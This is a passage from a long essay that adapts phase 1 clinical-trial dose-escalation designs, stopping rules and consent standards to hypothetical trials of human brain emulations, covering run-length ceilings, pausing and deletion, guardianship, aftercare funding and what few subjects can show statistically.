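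The design also drops a dose permanently if the data make it more than 95% likely that the dose's true toxicity rate exceeds the target. With a 30% target, this happens if all of the first three patients have toxicities, or four of the first six. If two of the first three subjects in an emulation trial panicked, the team would go down a level but could later return to the same run length. Cancer patients may accept that for a drug that might help them, but a board is very unlikely to accept it for an emulation trial.

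BOIN is easy for a committee of non-statisticians to audit, and the US Food and Drug Administration endorsed it for dose finding in 2021. Its weakness for emulations is that all its decisions depend on the target rate.

### How the rules compare in simulations

Nobody can rerun a real trial under a different rule, so statisticians compare rules by assuming a true risk of harm at each dose and simulating thousands of trials. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues compared eleven designs this way in 2016. In every scenario, the third dose was the correct choice, with a 20% risk. The risk at the fourth dose was 71%, 42% or 34%, depending on how steeply risk rose with dose.

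| Rule | Right dose (steep / medium / gentle curve) | Patients given too high a dose | Median patients per trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3+3 | 68% / 49% / 37% | 18–24% | 12–15 |
| Accelerated titration | 63% / 36% / 27% | 43–49% | 6–8 |
| Continual reassessment | 76% / 74% / 54% | 9–16% | 21–24 |
| BOIN | 72% / 59% / 40% | 9–13% | 21–24 |

The two newer rules look much better, but they also had data from the most patients. The percentages in the third column are misleading for anyone who cares about the number of people harmed, because they make accelerated titration look far worse than the other rules. Multiplying them by the average size of the trials shows that accelerated titration gave too high a dose to only slightly more people, about three or four compared with about two to three and a half under the other rules.

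Other comparisons mostly favour continual reassessment over 3+3. In *Changing the Paradigm for the Treatment and Development of New Therapies*, which concerns a kidney disease, continual reassessment found the right dose 62% of the time against 35% for 3+3 in one scenario, and was roughly ten percentage points ahead in two others. But the advantage disappeared when Hinsley, in *The continual reassessment method for phase I clinical trial design*, simulated trials with only three doses and up to 18 patients. In those trials, 3+3 found the right dose 46% of the time and continual reassessment between 36% and 49%, depending on the prior and the size of the groups. An early emulation trial would probably look more like Hinsley's, with few levels, few subjects and a poor prior.

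Larger trials also often miss the maximum tolerated dose. *BE-BOIN* compared four recent designs in trials that often enrolled 70 to 80 patients, and on average each design found that dose only 52% to 56% of the time.

The rules do particularly badly when the rate of harm jumps from one dose to the next. *Dose finding studies for therapies with late‐onset toxicities* (Barnett, Boix and colleagues, 2022) included a case where the first three doses harmed 5% of patients early on and the next three harmed 80%. Most designs gave the fourth dose to about as many patients as the third. Emulations could easily have a similar jump, for instance when a subject has been awake long enough to understand what has happened, and no rule that counts past harms could predict it.

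### Harms that take time to appear

Under all the rules so far, researchers wait until every patient has finished the observation window, which can be slow. *Handling Incomplete or Late-Onset Toxicities in Early-Phase Dose-Finding Clinical Trials* points out that if a patient joins every week and the window is four weeks, three earlier patients are still under observation when the fifth arrives. But shortening the window risks missing late toxicities. Barnett and colleagues cite a review of 445 patients in 36 early trials in which 57% of the severe toxicities came after the first cycle of treatment.

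The time-to-event version of the continual reassessment method gives partial weight to patients who have not finished their observation window. *Practicalities in running early-phase trials using the time-to-event continual reassessment method* (van Werkhoven, Hinsley and colleagues, 2020) explains the usual weighting. A patient who has gone *t* days without toxicity in a window of *T* days has a weight of *t*/*T*, so 10 days of a 30-day window count as a third of an observation. A patient who has a toxicity gets full weight at once. The weight multiplies the model's estimated risk. If that risk is 30%, a patient who finishes the window without toxicity contributes a factor of 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, and one who is a third of the way through contributes 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, which moves the estimate much less.

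This weighting assumes that harm is equally likely on every day of the window. Investigators can change it if they expect a different pattern. In one of van Werkhoven and colleagues' trials, the first three months of a one-year window carried half the weight because doctors expected about half the toxicities to occur in that time.

With emulations, the assumption could fail in either direction. If the shock of waking causes most of the distress, a subject who is calm after one minute has already provided most of the evidence. But if a counter overflows after 24.9 subjective days, a subject watched for 20 of 30 days would count as two-thirds of an observation and provide no evidence about that fault.

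An emulation team also has less need for the method, because it can pause the other subjects without harming them while it waits. Van Werkhoven and colleagues suggest that, before waiting, investigators apply the rule twice, first assuming that every unfinished patient will come to harm and then that none will. If the result is the same both times, waiting cannot change it. An emulation team could adapt this check and move to the next level only if the rule would still allow it assuming that every unfinished subject will come to harm.

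#### Using the moment of harm

When run length is the dose, follow-up time also measures the dose received. A subject who panics 40 seconds into a planned ten-minute run has shown that 40 seconds was too long for them, and a subject who completes ten minutes has also tolerated every shorter length. The 3+3 and BOIN designs do not use this information.

Barnett and colleagues tested a design by Sinclair and Whitehead that keeps it. The design estimates the risk in each period among people who reached that period unharmed, here called *h*, and combines the periods:

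risk of the whole run = 1 − (1 − *h*₁)(1 − *h*₂)(1 − *h*₃)

In an invented example, one of 20 subjects has an event in the first minute. Twelve subjects continue, and none has an event before the tenth minute. Ten continue past that point, and one has an event within the hour. The estimated risk of a one-hour run is then 1 − 0.95 × 1 × 0.9, or 14.5%.

This design was one of the two most promising of the eight that Barnett and colleagues compared. Its serious flaw was that it stopped for safety in only 29% of trials when every dose was unsafe, apparently because its prior on the lowest dose was too strong. An emulation team would face two further problems. If it lets only the calmest subjects continue, the later periods will look safer than they are. And subjects who expect to wake for a minute may feel different during it from subjects who expect an hour, so the early part of a long run may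 not match a short run.

### When two settings change at once

Eventually a team will want to change something besides run length, such as the richness of the surroundings, and may not know which of two possible next levels is riskier. Drug combinations raise the same difficulty, and a single drug can too. *Implementing the time-to-event continual reassessment method in the presence of partial orders* (Patel, Brock and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial of a drug given alongside radiotherapy for head and neck cancer. One level was 40 milligrams twice a day for ten days. Two possible next steps were the same dose for 20 days and double the dose for ten. Both were clearly higher than the first level, but nobody knew which was more toxic.

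Statisticians call this a partial ordering, because they can rank some pairs of treatments and not others. The same thing happens in a small grid for emulations:

| | Quiet room, one familiar person | Busy street, many strangers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | A | B |
| 10 minutes | C | D |
| 1 hour | E | F |

Any move down the table or to the right is a step up, as long as a busy street is more demanding than a quiet room. So A is the lowest setting and F the highest, D is above both B and C, and E is above C. Three pairs have no clear order: B and C, B and E, and D and E. For example, a minute in the street could be worse than an hour in the room, or much easier. If the team had picked a dark, silent room as its low setting, it could not have ranked the columns, because having less to sense isn't reliably gentler.

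*Bayesian model averaging for partial ordering continual reassessment methods* (Kovačević, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists the five complete rankings that fit a grid of this shape. *Applying the Partial Order Continual Reassessment Method to High‐Dimensional Treatment Combinations* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports 24,024 possible rankings for a four-by-four grid and 48 for three variables with only two settings each.

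One solution is to run continual reassessment under several rankings and use whichever fits the data best. Patel and colleagues had only two rankings to consider and treated them as equally likely. In their simulations, when one level had exactly the target risk, the method found it between 43% and 78% of the time, whichever ranking was true. Kovačević and colleagues found that the estimates can jump illogically when the favoured ranking changes, and that averaging over all the rankings makes this rarer.

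#### Changing one thing at a time

The simpler solution is to change one setting per step. Each step is then clearly up or down, and if a subject becomes distressed, the team knows which change to suspect first. Patel and colleagues note that a fixed path through the grid can miss the best combination. In a cancer trial, that might mean missing the most effective treatment, but the loss is small in an emulation trial because there is no cure to find.

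However, changing one setting at a time does not make every step small. After A, C and E have gone well, moving from E to F changes only the surroundings, but it puts a subject in a busy street for an hour when nobody has spent even a minute there. The two settings may also interact, since crowds that are interesting for a minute can be exhausting after an hour. The team should go from E back to B, then to D, and only then to F. This adds two levels, but I can see little reason to skip them, given how few resources a one-minute run takes.

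### What rate of harm to accept

Cancer trials commonly aim for dose-limiting toxicities in 20% to 33% of patients, and Wheeler and colleagues mention trials that aimed as high as 40%. Barnett and colleagues explain that the target depends on the disease, the other treatments available and the expected benefit. Patients in these trials have few alternatives, and doctors can treat many dose-limiting toxicities, such as a low white cell count.

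There is no established treatment for an emulation in terror beyond stopping the run. The best argument for a high target rate of harm is that longer runs give the subject more life, and many people would take considerable risks for that. I find this persuasive for a subject who has been awake, understands the risk and asks to go on, but it doesn't justify choosing a rate of harm in advance for people who have not yet woken. A team can also lengthen runs in small steps without a target rate.

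Under continual reassessment or BOIN, the team keeps lengthening runs until the share of subjects harmed is close to a chosen target. With a target of 20%, it would be searching for the run length that gives one subject in five a panic attack, a spell of delirium or something worse. The European Medicines Agency considers trials that seek a maximum tolerated dose inappropriate for healthy volunteers, and the same objection applies here.

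Lowering the target makes the rule very strict after the first harm but does little to prevent that harm. With a 5% target, the BOIN formulas give boundaries of about 3.9% and 5.9%. After a single event, the trial could not move to the next length until 26 subjects had run at the current one. But it would still move up after three uneventful runs, and a length that harms 20% of subjects produces three uneventful runs about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51).

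A single rate also combines very different harms. An extension of BOIN sets a separate limit for each kind of toxicity and raises the dose only if the rate of every kind is low enough. A board could use the same idea to tolerate occasional mild confusion but no terror.

The board could not look up the right target rate of dose-limiting events anywhere. After the TGN1412 trial, the Royal Statistical Society called for public debate and research on the greatest risk that healthy volunteers should face, which suggests that even ordinary medicine had no settled answer. Until there is one for emulations, a better rule is to set no target. The team moves to the next level only after runs without any dose-limiting event, and one such event suspends further steps until the team has found the cause. If the board wants a figure, it should treat that figure as an upper limit, knowing that a handful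 of subjects could never prove the true rate was below it.

### What a review board needs before approving a step

In a drug trial, a safety committee decides whether to follow the escalation rule's recommendation. The European Medicines Agency requires the committee's conclusions in writing before the trial moves to the next level, and asks sponsors to consider including experts from outside the study. The protocol must state the largest dose increase allowed from one group to the next. The team can lengthen a review if the data justify it, but needs a formal amendment to shorten one.

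Wheeler and colleagues recommend giving the committee a table of every adverse event by type and grade, along with the estimated risk at each dose and its uncertainty. For an emulation trial, the board should also have:

- the simulated duration of each run, counted by the software, with the longest individual exposure as well as the average
- the monitor's recordings and alarms, with an estimate of how much distress it would miss
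- a comparison of the snapshots from before and after the run
- each subject's own account, and their answer about whether to continue, taken by somebody who does not work for the team
- confirmation that the software, hardware, time step and simulated body are the same as before, or a list of changes
- results from animal emulations that have already run for longer than the proposed step
- a written forecast of what the next run will be like.

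The Royal Statistical Society asked for an advance estimate of how many adverse reactions each dose would cause, which is similar to the last item. Comparing a forecast with the result shows how well the team understands the emulation. If the team expected mild disorientation but the subject was cheerful and fully alert, the team evidently understands the emulation less well than it thought and has a reason to repeat the level, even though nothing bad happened.

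The protocol also has to specify how to count unfinished runs. In van Werkhoven and colleagues' olaparib trial, patients who took less than 80% of the drug and had no toxicity counted for less, while any toxicity counted in full. By the same principle, a ten-minute run that crashes after six uneventful minutes should count as six minutes, but if the emulation has a panic attack before the crash, the panic attack should count in full.

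Committees can overrule the recommendation in either direction. The leukaemia investigators did so to slow their trial. In the rViscumin trial, the eleventh patient had severe weakness, a dose-limiting toxicity. Much later, when another patient had a dose-limiting toxicity, the committee reclassified the eleventh patient's case because the weakness had cleared up within a day. The estimated risks fell, and the next patient got a higher dose. The decision may well have been medically sound, but the committee had changed what counted as harm after seeing the results. An emulation board should be able to refuse or shorten a step that the rule allows, but not to approve one that the rule forbids. If the board thinks a definition of harm is wrong, it can change the definition for future runs and leave the old events on the record.

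## Setting a ceiling and stopping a run

The rules allow a longer run after each one that goes well, so the protocol also has to set a maximum length. It must also specify what happens to the emulation after the trial, because, unlike a drug trial volunteer who can go home, an emulation can go on living only if somebody keeps running it on a computer.

### Maximum tolerated dose and maximum exposure

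A maximum exposure is a limit that investigators choose beforehand, and they stop there even if no participant has had any ill effects, whereas they find a maximum tolerated dose by causing harm. The European Medicines Agency's objection to seeking a maximum tolerated dose applies only to trials in healthy volunteers. The British Pharmacological Society's *Response to EMA Guidelines investigational medicinal products* says the agency's consultation draft called the approach "unethical" for these volunteers. It objected that the maximum tolerated dose was often the main outcome of such trials.

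For healthy volunteers, the agency generally wants the ceiling to fall within the range of doses that produce the drug's biological effect. Once a drug has completely blocked its target, for example, a higher dose brings no further benefit. Investigators who want to go past the ceiling need approval for a formal amendment. They must also compare the ceiling with the highest individual exposure, not the group's average. If the ceiling is 25 minutes and three emulations run for 18, 18 and 30 minutes, the average is 22 minutes, but one emulation has exceeded the ceiling.

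A maximum tolerated run length would also be a strange measure, because any run that lasts long enough will include some distress. By a common estimate, about 11% of American adults have a panic attack in a given year. If each year's risk were independent, 20% of ordinary people would have had one within about 1.9 years. A trial that counted panic attacks as toxicity and used a 20% target would therefore set the limit for healthy people at about 1.9 years.

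### Healthy volunteer or dying patient

The healthy-volunteer standard is easiest to challenge when the donor was dying and hoped to survive as an emulation. Live Science compares destroying a brain to scan it with assisted suicide that has an unknown chance of success. If the emulation is the donor's survival, a 25-minute ceiling withholds the treatment for which the donor gave up their last days. Regulators allow more risk when the alternative is death. In patients with advanced cancer, the European Medicines Agency lets investigators exceed the highest dose tested in animals if they can justify it. Taylor (2026) reports in *Euro Roundup* that in August 2026 the agency was also consulting on streamlined animal and laboratory testing for other life-threatening diseases.

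Investigators can pause an emulation without its condition worsening, whereas a cancer patient's tumour keeps growing during a delay. There is also no reason to think an emulation benefits from a run long enough to distress it.

The subject's position can also change once it has woken. Bostrom (2001), in *Ethical Principles in the Creation of Artificial Minds*, distinguishes morally between beings that exist and beings that will exist only if we create them. If an emulation is a new person, there is no one to treat before the first run. But if that run leaves the emulation with recurring panic, it becomes a patient in the ordinary sense. The chance of repairing the fault in a longer run could then justify a risk that a longer memory test could not. The trial should start with the ceiling for healthy volunteers and handle any repair as treatment, with its own estimate of benefit.

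### The lowest dose that answers the question

Cancer researchers have themselves been moving away from the maximum tolerated dose. In 2021, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) launched *Project Optimus* to change how companies choose doses of cancer drugs. The FDA's *Optimizing the Dosage of Human Prescription Drugs and Biological Products* (2024) explains why. With older chemotherapy, a small increase in dose could make a large difference, so doctors gave as much as people could bear. Many newer drugs act on one molecular pathway, and a dose well below the maximum may work about as well. Patients also take them for months or years, so even mild diarrhoea can eventually make someone stop taking them.

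The FDA now asks for an "optimized" dosage, meaning one that either best balances benefit and risk or achieves the desired effect with the least toxicity. It recommends randomly assigning patients to different doses, in a trial that need not be large enough to prove one dose superior. Pharmacy Times (2025) cites the lung cancer drug tarlatamab as an example of the change. The drug's developers compared 10 milligrams with 100, and tumours shrank in 40% of patients on the lower dose and 32% on the higher. The agency approved the lower dose. But when the maker of another lung cancer drug, sotorasib, tested 240 milligrams against the approved 960, the higher dose shrank more tumours and stayed in use.

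The share of early cancer protocols with a formal plan for optimising the dose rose from under 20% in 2021 to a majority by 2024, according to *Regulatory challenges and current policy for cardiotoxicity detection in oncology drug development*. Pharmaphorum's *Dose optimisation in oncology* reports that the FDA's Mirat Shah said at a conference in April 2026 that companies still interpret the agency's expectations differently. In *Evaluating Early‐Stage Oncology Clinical Trial Designs in the Era of Project Optimus*, Riviere, Andrillon and colleagues (2026) reviewed 722 papers on dose-finding, about two-thirds of which proposed a new design or extended an old one. Yet most of the practical detail on dose-finding in the FDA's January 2026 draft guidance on Bayesian trials concerns designs that look for the maximum tolerated dose. Mukherjee (2026), in *Bayesian Approaches in Drug Development*,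 objects that such designs can't identify the best dose because they measure only toxicity, not benefit.

An emulation trial that counted only distress would have the same defect, since nothing in its results would show that a run was already long enough. In an early trial the main benefit is information, so the team should work out how long a run it needs to answer a stated question. Suppose it wants to know whether the emulation can form new memories. The test might take 20 subjective minutes (all figures in this example are invented):

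| Part of the run | Subjective minutes |
|---|---|
| Waking and hearing an explanation | 3 |
| Listening to a short story and repeating it | 3 |
| Talking about something else | 10 |
| Recalling the story | 2 |
| Saying how it felt and preparing for the pause | 2 |

Adding five minutes for interruptions sets the ceiling at 25 minutes for each subject and 75 minutes in total for subjects from three donors. If the risk of a dose-limiting event is 0.5% per minute, a 20-minute run has a 9.5% risk. A team looking for the maximum tolerated length, with a target risk of 20%, would continue to about 45 minutes, doubling the risk to each subject without learning anything more about memory. The team should also ask whether a shorter test would be enough. People with severe amnesia can lose a story within minutes of being distracted, so a five-minute conversation might suffice, which would cut the run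 to 15 minutes and the risk to 7.2%.

A team could get round this rule by choosing a demanding question, such as whether an emulation can hold a job for a year. The board therefore has to judge whether the question is worth the exposure and approve a new ceiling for each new question.

BioCentury's *Biotechs seek clarity on dose optimization* reports that Jeffrey Moscow of the US National Institutes of Health warned that the FDA's approach would slow the development of cancer drugs and make it much more expensive. That is a serious objection when patients are dying for lack of a drug. It is weaker for emulations, because their subjects lose little by waiting a few months between questions.

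### Stopping one run, one level or the whole trial

A ceiling applies to runs that go well, so a protocol also needs rules for stopping runs that go badly. In drug trials, the European Medicines Agency requires stopping rules that halt dosing immediately and state whether the halt is temporary or final. In healthy volunteers, one serious reaction to the drug is enough to stop dosing. "Serious" refers to the reaction's outcome, such as a hospital stay, while "severe" refers to its intensity. Dosing also stops if two people in the same group have severe reactions that are not serious, even if the reactions affect different organs.

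The agency wants separate decisions about the individual, the group, further escalation and the trial as a whole. An emulation protocol could do this as follows, with dose-limiting events defined in advance:

| What stops | Trigger | Condition for restarting |
|---|---|---|
| One subject's run | A dose-limiting event, a request to stop, a monitor alarm, a loss of monitoring, or reaching the ceiling | Staff review the recordings, and the subject agrees in a short conversation |
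| All runs at that length or longer, and any others on the same software | One dose-limiting event in any subject | The team corrects the cause and restarts at a shorter length |
| All research runs | A severe event that nobody can explain, a failure of the automatic stop, or a second dose-limiting event after a correction | The board approves a new protocol |

The restart at a shorter length follows the agency's rule that after a dose triggers a stopping rule, investigators may use only a lower or intermediate dose.

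When a drug trial ends early, investigators stop giving the drug but continue to care for the participants. If an emulation team ended its trial by shutting down the computers, it would also stop the subjects themselves. The third row of the table therefore covers only stopping the research, and the protocol needs a separate plan for the subjects.

### What stopping does to the subject and the evidence

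The first response to trouble should be to pause the run. If a program that isn't running has no experiences, a pause ends distress immediately. It also preserves the exact state in which the distress occurred. Martine Rothblatt, a technology entrepreneur, proposes something similar in *Creating Ethical Beings Ethically*, an IEET essay on software copies of people. She compares testing these copies to a phase 1 drug trial, with a small part of the mind running briefly at first, and suggests promptly putting a copy into "sleep-mode" if instruments show a serious problem.

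However, a pause stops distress without relieving it. A subject paused during a panic attack will still be having it when the run resumes, even if the team has spent months studying the recordings, so something has to change before the restart. Engineers could add a simulated sedative or correct the fault, and someone the subject knows could be there to speak to them from the first second.

Slowing the emulation is almost always worse than pausing it, because the distress continues and the change in speed makes the rest of the run hard to compare with earlier runs. Slowing is mainly useful when the automatic stop has failed.

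#### Returning to a snapshot

The team could instead restart from a snapshot taken before the trouble, but it would have to decide what to do with the distressed branch, which still exists in its last stored state. BioEdge asks whether an emulation is really dead if identical copies remain, and whether repeated deletion would respect its dignity. The answer depends largely on how far the branches have diverged. Patients sedated for a medical procedure often remember nothing of the last half hour, and few people would say that somebody died. Losing a branch that had lived for ten years and made friends would be much more like a death.

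Restarting can also bias the results. If the emulation panics in half of its runs and the team restarts it until it stays calm, they have a 97% chance of getting a calm run within five attempts (1 − 0.5⁵). The results therefore have to include every branch, even those the team abandons. Deleting a distressed branch would also destroy the best evidence of what went wrong.

#### Ending for good

An emulation ends for good only when someone destroys every snapshot from which it could run again. Epicurus argued that death cannot harm us because we no longer exist when it comes. Most philosophers who disagree think that death harms people by depriving them of the good life they would otherwise have had. On that view, deletion harms a subject who could have had a good life, even if it happens instantly and during a pause. Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain*, which reports on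 Sandberg's proposals, also counts the loss of future experiences as a potential harm to conscious software.

A long pause can do some of the same damage. The subject's friends grow old in the meantime, and the company storing the snapshot may fail. If the chance of losing a snapshot were 1% a year (an invented figure), the chance of losing it within 50 years would be about 40%. If no date is set for reviewing the pause, the snapshot can be lost without anyone having decided to delete it.

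#### Continuing in better conditions

If the subject is well and wants to go on, or if its distress came from the surroundings, the team can end the research and let it live somewhere more comfortable. Only this way of ending the research lets the subject go on with its life, as a drug volunteer does after going home. After the move, the run no longer tests the original length under the original conditions, but it can reveal delayed harms.

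A subject in aftercare soon passes the research ceiling, so a team could easily evade the ceiling by relabelling a long experiment as care. To prevent this, someone outside the team should control the subject's daily life, and the team should use the recordings only to look for harm. The subject must also be free to refuse tests without losing the computer it runs on.

The promise of aftercare also matters during the trial. A subject who expects to be deleted after 20 minutes would have good reason to be afraid. When the subject wakes, researchers should explain that the run will end in a pause and say when the next conversation will take place.

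### Withdrawal and requests for deletion

People in ordinary research may leave at any time without giving a reason. An emulation that asks to stop may want no further tests, or it may want to be paused or deleted. Staff should end the tests at once and ask which it means. If the emulation is too distressed to answer, staff should pause it.

Linssen and Koene describe a suffering emulation that asks its operator to end the simulation and destroy the backups, which they compare to euthanasia. They note that operators may have different moral views and that regulations may limit what an emulation can choose. The case for allowing deletion is strong. As long as a snapshot exists, somebody could run it again in conditions the subject never agreed to. Linssen and Koene give the example of a computer virus that tortures emulations until somebody pays a ransom. An emulation also cannot end its own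 life, so refusing its request leaves it with less control over its death than almost any human adult has.

The case for caution is that the wish to die may result from a fault that engineers can correct. Laws on assisted dying often address similar doubts by requiring a delay. Oregon's original law, for example, required at least 15 days between two spoken requests. But an emulation can reconsider only while it is running, and if it is suffering, running it longer prolongs the suffering. The delay should therefore consist of a few short conversations, with attempts to repair the fault during the pauses between them. The conversations must all take place in a single continuing branch, because asking the same question three times from the same snapshot would probably produce the same answer each time, which would not show that the wish had lasted.

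#### When the subject may lack capacity

English law treats people as able to make a decision if they can understand the relevant information, retain it long enough to decide, weigh it up and communicate a choice. Delirium or a memory fault could leave an emulation unable to do this. The standard should depend on what the subject asks for. A pause is reversible, so staff should grant one even to a confused subject, whereas deletion requires clear evidence that the subject understands the choice.

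If the subject can't decide, someone else has to decide for them, guided by any instructions the donor left. IEET suggests a guardian, such as a review board, a specialist psychiatrist or a lawyer, and requires whoever gives consent to put the subject's interests ahead of the experiment's success. The research team should not have this role, because its interests could bias it either way. It would keep valuable data by refusing a deletion request and save the cost of care by granting one.

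The hardest cases are badly damaged emulations that may never express a wish. Sandberg suggested in Live Science that researchers might be ethically forbidden to shut them down. A guardian could keep such a subject paused in the hope of a later repair and review the decision every few years. If experts agreed that repair was impossible and that any further run would cause severe suffering, deletion would be easier to defend than indefinite storage.

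#### What deletion should cover

In many drug trials, investigators keep the data they collected before a participant withdrew. An emulation team could similarly keep test scores, monitoring data and a written account of any harm. It should not keep a snapshot or anything else it could use to restart the subject, since a snapshot is much more than a record of them.

The decision is more complicated when an emulation has branched, because one branch can ask for its own deletion but has no right to demand the deletion of another, which may be enjoying its life. The snapshot they both started from belongs to neither alone. A branch that suffered could reasonably object to anyone restarting that snapshot, because the new branch might suffer in the same way, and the guardian should give that objection great weight.

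### Protecting the subject from its protectors

All these rights depend on the people who control the computer. Chomanski illustrates the problem with a genie who offers to let a frozen embryo become a child, on the condition that a man called Balthasar gets a device that can change the child's mood or personality, or kill the child, at the press of a button. The offer may be acceptable in a world where everyone always acts justly, but not in one where people enjoy cruelty. In the real world, it depends on what restrains Balthasar.

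Chomanski regards people as extremely vulnerable if they need something to flourish and can get it only from one party, which is free to withhold it. A first emulation would depend on its laboratory for computing time in this way. Sandberg has suggested that emulations should own their hardware or have legal protection for it, but Chomanski replies that the people enforcing such a law would be as fallible as the scientists.

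Chomanski has similar doubts about official protectors. Interest groups could capture a body that licensed the creation of emulations. Several studies found that child protection investigations had no effect on children's wellbeing, and there is little good evidence on how well research ethics boards protect participants. He would rather have agencies compete to protect emulations. Emulations would pay these agencies from their own earnings and could switch if dissatisfied. They might also choose their citizenship, so that countries would compete to treat them well.

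Private protection is more promising for a large population of working emulations than for the first one, which would have no income and perhaps no other computer able to run it. Evidence that public institutions often fail also doesn't show that private ones would do better, and someone having a panic attack is in no state to compare providers. But Chomanski notes that if an emulation is the same person as its donor, the donor could arrange protection beforehand. A trial could require this whether or not they are the same person. Before the scan, the donor would choose an outside organisation with the power to pause any run. A trust fund would pay the organisation, so the laboratory could not threaten to cut off its money.

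The organisation should also be able to move the subject to another operator. Linssen and Koene expect this to be possible when the two operators use comparable models, but warn that specialised hardware could tie an emulation to one operator. The team should test a transfer with an animal emulation first, because testing with the human snapshot would start another branch of the person the test was meant to protect.

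For animal emulations, which can't sign contracts, Chomanski suggests letting outsiders sue on their behalf and keep part of the damages. He admits that this would give those outsiders a financial interest in finding abuse. The same right would help a human emulation that could not speak, provided that any payment did not depend on keeping it running.

### Paying for aftercare

The Carboncopies Foundation's *Ethics Framework* asks who is responsible for an emulated mind's wellbeing and calls for oversight to be in place before it is needed. A sponsor that starts a run should accept that responsibility, including the cost of continuing the run, which could be very large. The K supercomputer drew about 12.7 megawatts, which would cost roughly $11 million a year at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. Its cerebellum model ran 578 times slower than real time, so one subjective year would have cost about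 $6.4 billion in electricity alone.

A human emulation would run on later, cheaper machines. Suppose one subjective hour at real speed costs $100, an invented figure that comes to about $880,000 a year. If the price never fell, a fund that earned 2% a year after inflation would need $44 million to pay for it indefinitely. If the price halved every three years, the total cost would be only about $4.3 million, however long the subject lived. Staff would then cost far more than computing, because salaries would not fall in the same way. Paying a guardian, a psychiatrist and an engineer a combined $500,000 a year would require another $25 million in the fund.

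Storing a subject is much cheaper than caring for one. A snapshot with ten bytes for each of 100 trillion synapses would fill one petabyte, which a commercial archive can hold for around $12,000 a year. A sponsor short of money would therefore be tempted to pause its subjects and never restart them. Before each subject first wakes, the board should require the full sum for that subject, about $29 million in this example, to be in a trust that the sponsor's creditors cannot touch.

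This requirement would also limit how many people a trial could create. If all 45 subjects of a 3+3 trial needed lifelong care, the fund would have to hold $1.3 billion.

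## Whether a trial can proceed one subject at a time

If every subject needs money for lifelong care, the first trial will have very few subjects, perhaps only one. Drug trials are rarely that small. A team with a single emulation has to decide what would count as a second subject and how much it can conclude without one.

### Donors, emulations and branches

Suppose a team scans one donor and starts three branches from the same snapshot. It runs the first branch twice and the other two once each. Reporting that "four subjects came through unharmed" would be badly misleading, because the four runs came from three branches of one donor.

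Whether to count donors or branches depends on the purpose. A study of how people differ should count donors, because the three branches share the same memories and fears. Branches are the right unit for limiting harm, since one can be in pain while the others are calm.

A protocol can count branches separately without settling philosophers' disagreements about identity, because if the branches are all one person, the team has only kept more records than it needed. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), a survey of people who work on preserving bodies or brains for later revival, notes that some supporters of emulation regard every branch as a distinct person from the start and its termination as a death. In her IEET essay, Martine Rothblatt takes nearly the opposite view, that a software copy and its original are one person.

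Existing rules may not require anyone to count subjects. *Cognitive Digital Twins* (2026), a paper on AI systems that model particular people, finds the Belmont Report's principles of respect for persons, beneficence and justice useful here. That 1979 report is a foundation of American research ethics, but many simulations of people may not officially qualify as research, such as one an employer uses to predict burnout. A company could similarly avoid review by calling its first emulation run a product test. The paper proposes review in proportion to risk, which would remove the advantage of relabelling.

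### Why the donor's consent may not cover the emulation

Rothblatt offers two solutions to the problem that nobody can consent to their own creation. The first treats the copy and the original as the same person. She argues that making a software copy is a change to oneself, much like plastic surgery, which people may have as much of as they like. The second treats the copy as a newborn, whose parents can consent to experimental treatment on its behalf.

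The Terasem experiment, which Rothblatt helped to set up, collects personal records in the hope that software will one day turn them into a conscious copy of the person. On the consent form, participants say whether they agree to revival as a "cyber consciousness" and, separately, to a later move into a biological body. Asking about each step is sensible, but a trial team would have to ask about much more, such as how many branches it may start and what it may do with one that suffers.

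Even if the donor and the emulation are the same person, the donor's signature authorizes less than Rothblatt's argument requires. A volunteer can withdraw after signing a consent form, so the signature permits the team to begin but not to continue against the subject's wishes.

If the donor and the emulation are different people, the donor is more like a parent, whose authority is limited. US rules generally let parents enrol a child in research with more than a minor risk only if the child might benefit directly. Experimental treatment for a sick newborn can meet that condition, but a memory experiment on a healthy emulation can't.

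Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, use the story of Emma, an imaginary emulation that a company trains to be useful and safe, to raise a further difficulty. The company might try to shape Emma into someone who agrees to her treatment, but it would have to start before she could consent to being shaped. Her makers also created her by averaging the brain scans of thousands of volunteers, so no donor has a better claim than the rest to speak for her.

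An emulation of one person avoids part of this problem, because its values come from the donor's life and not from the laboratory. But the laboratory chooses the donor, and will probably choose an enthusiast. One respondent to the biostasis survey observed that a faithful emulation of someone keen to survive this way would, by definition, still say so. The emulation's "yes" on waking is therefore partly a sign of fidelity, and is much less informative than a "no" would be.

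Bradley and Saad also want stronger evidence of consent when a procedure could seriously harm someone mainly for the benefit of others, as doctors do before someone donates a kidney to a stranger. They add that consent may not last if the subject's psychology changes a great deal. The brain donor's consent, with a guardian's approval, should therefore cover the scan and the first short waking. The emulation should then decide for itself about each longer run.

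An emulation needs full information to consent to a trial. The Royal Statistical Society recommends a standard it calls "open protocol, hidden allocation", under which volunteers learn everything about a trial's design except which treatment they will get. As far as the society knew, nobody had explicitly told the TGN1412 volunteers that only two in eight would receive a placebo. An emulation should know how many other branches exist, whether any came to harm and what will happen to it afterwards. If the team stores a snapshot just after the subject agrees, every branch started from it will remember agreeing, even if nobody had mentioned branches, so that memory doesn't prove informed consent.

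### What one subject can show

Suppose each emulation has the same probability *p* of a dose-limiting event, independently of the others. Then *n* subjects all escape with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that would make such luck a one-in-twenty event:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Subjects, none harmed | 95% upper bound on the risk |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
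| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| about 1,000 | 0.3% |

The bound is the highest risk reasonably consistent with the result, not an estimate of the risk. After one uneventful subject, almost any level of risk remains plausible. The bound in the last row matches the rate of serious adverse events that Emanuel and colleagues found among healthy volunteers, so a team would need about a thousand uneventful subjects to show that emulation was as safe as an ordinary phase 1 trial.

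These figures also assume that the team notices every event. If its monitor detects only 38% of distress, as in the earlier pessimistic example, the bounds rise to 68% for ten subjects and 13% for 59.

One subject can be enough to show that a run is too dangerous, but showing that it is safe takes far more. If the only subject panics, the same reasoning gives a *lower* bound of 5% on the risk of panic, which is enough to suspend longer runs under a healthy-volunteer standard.

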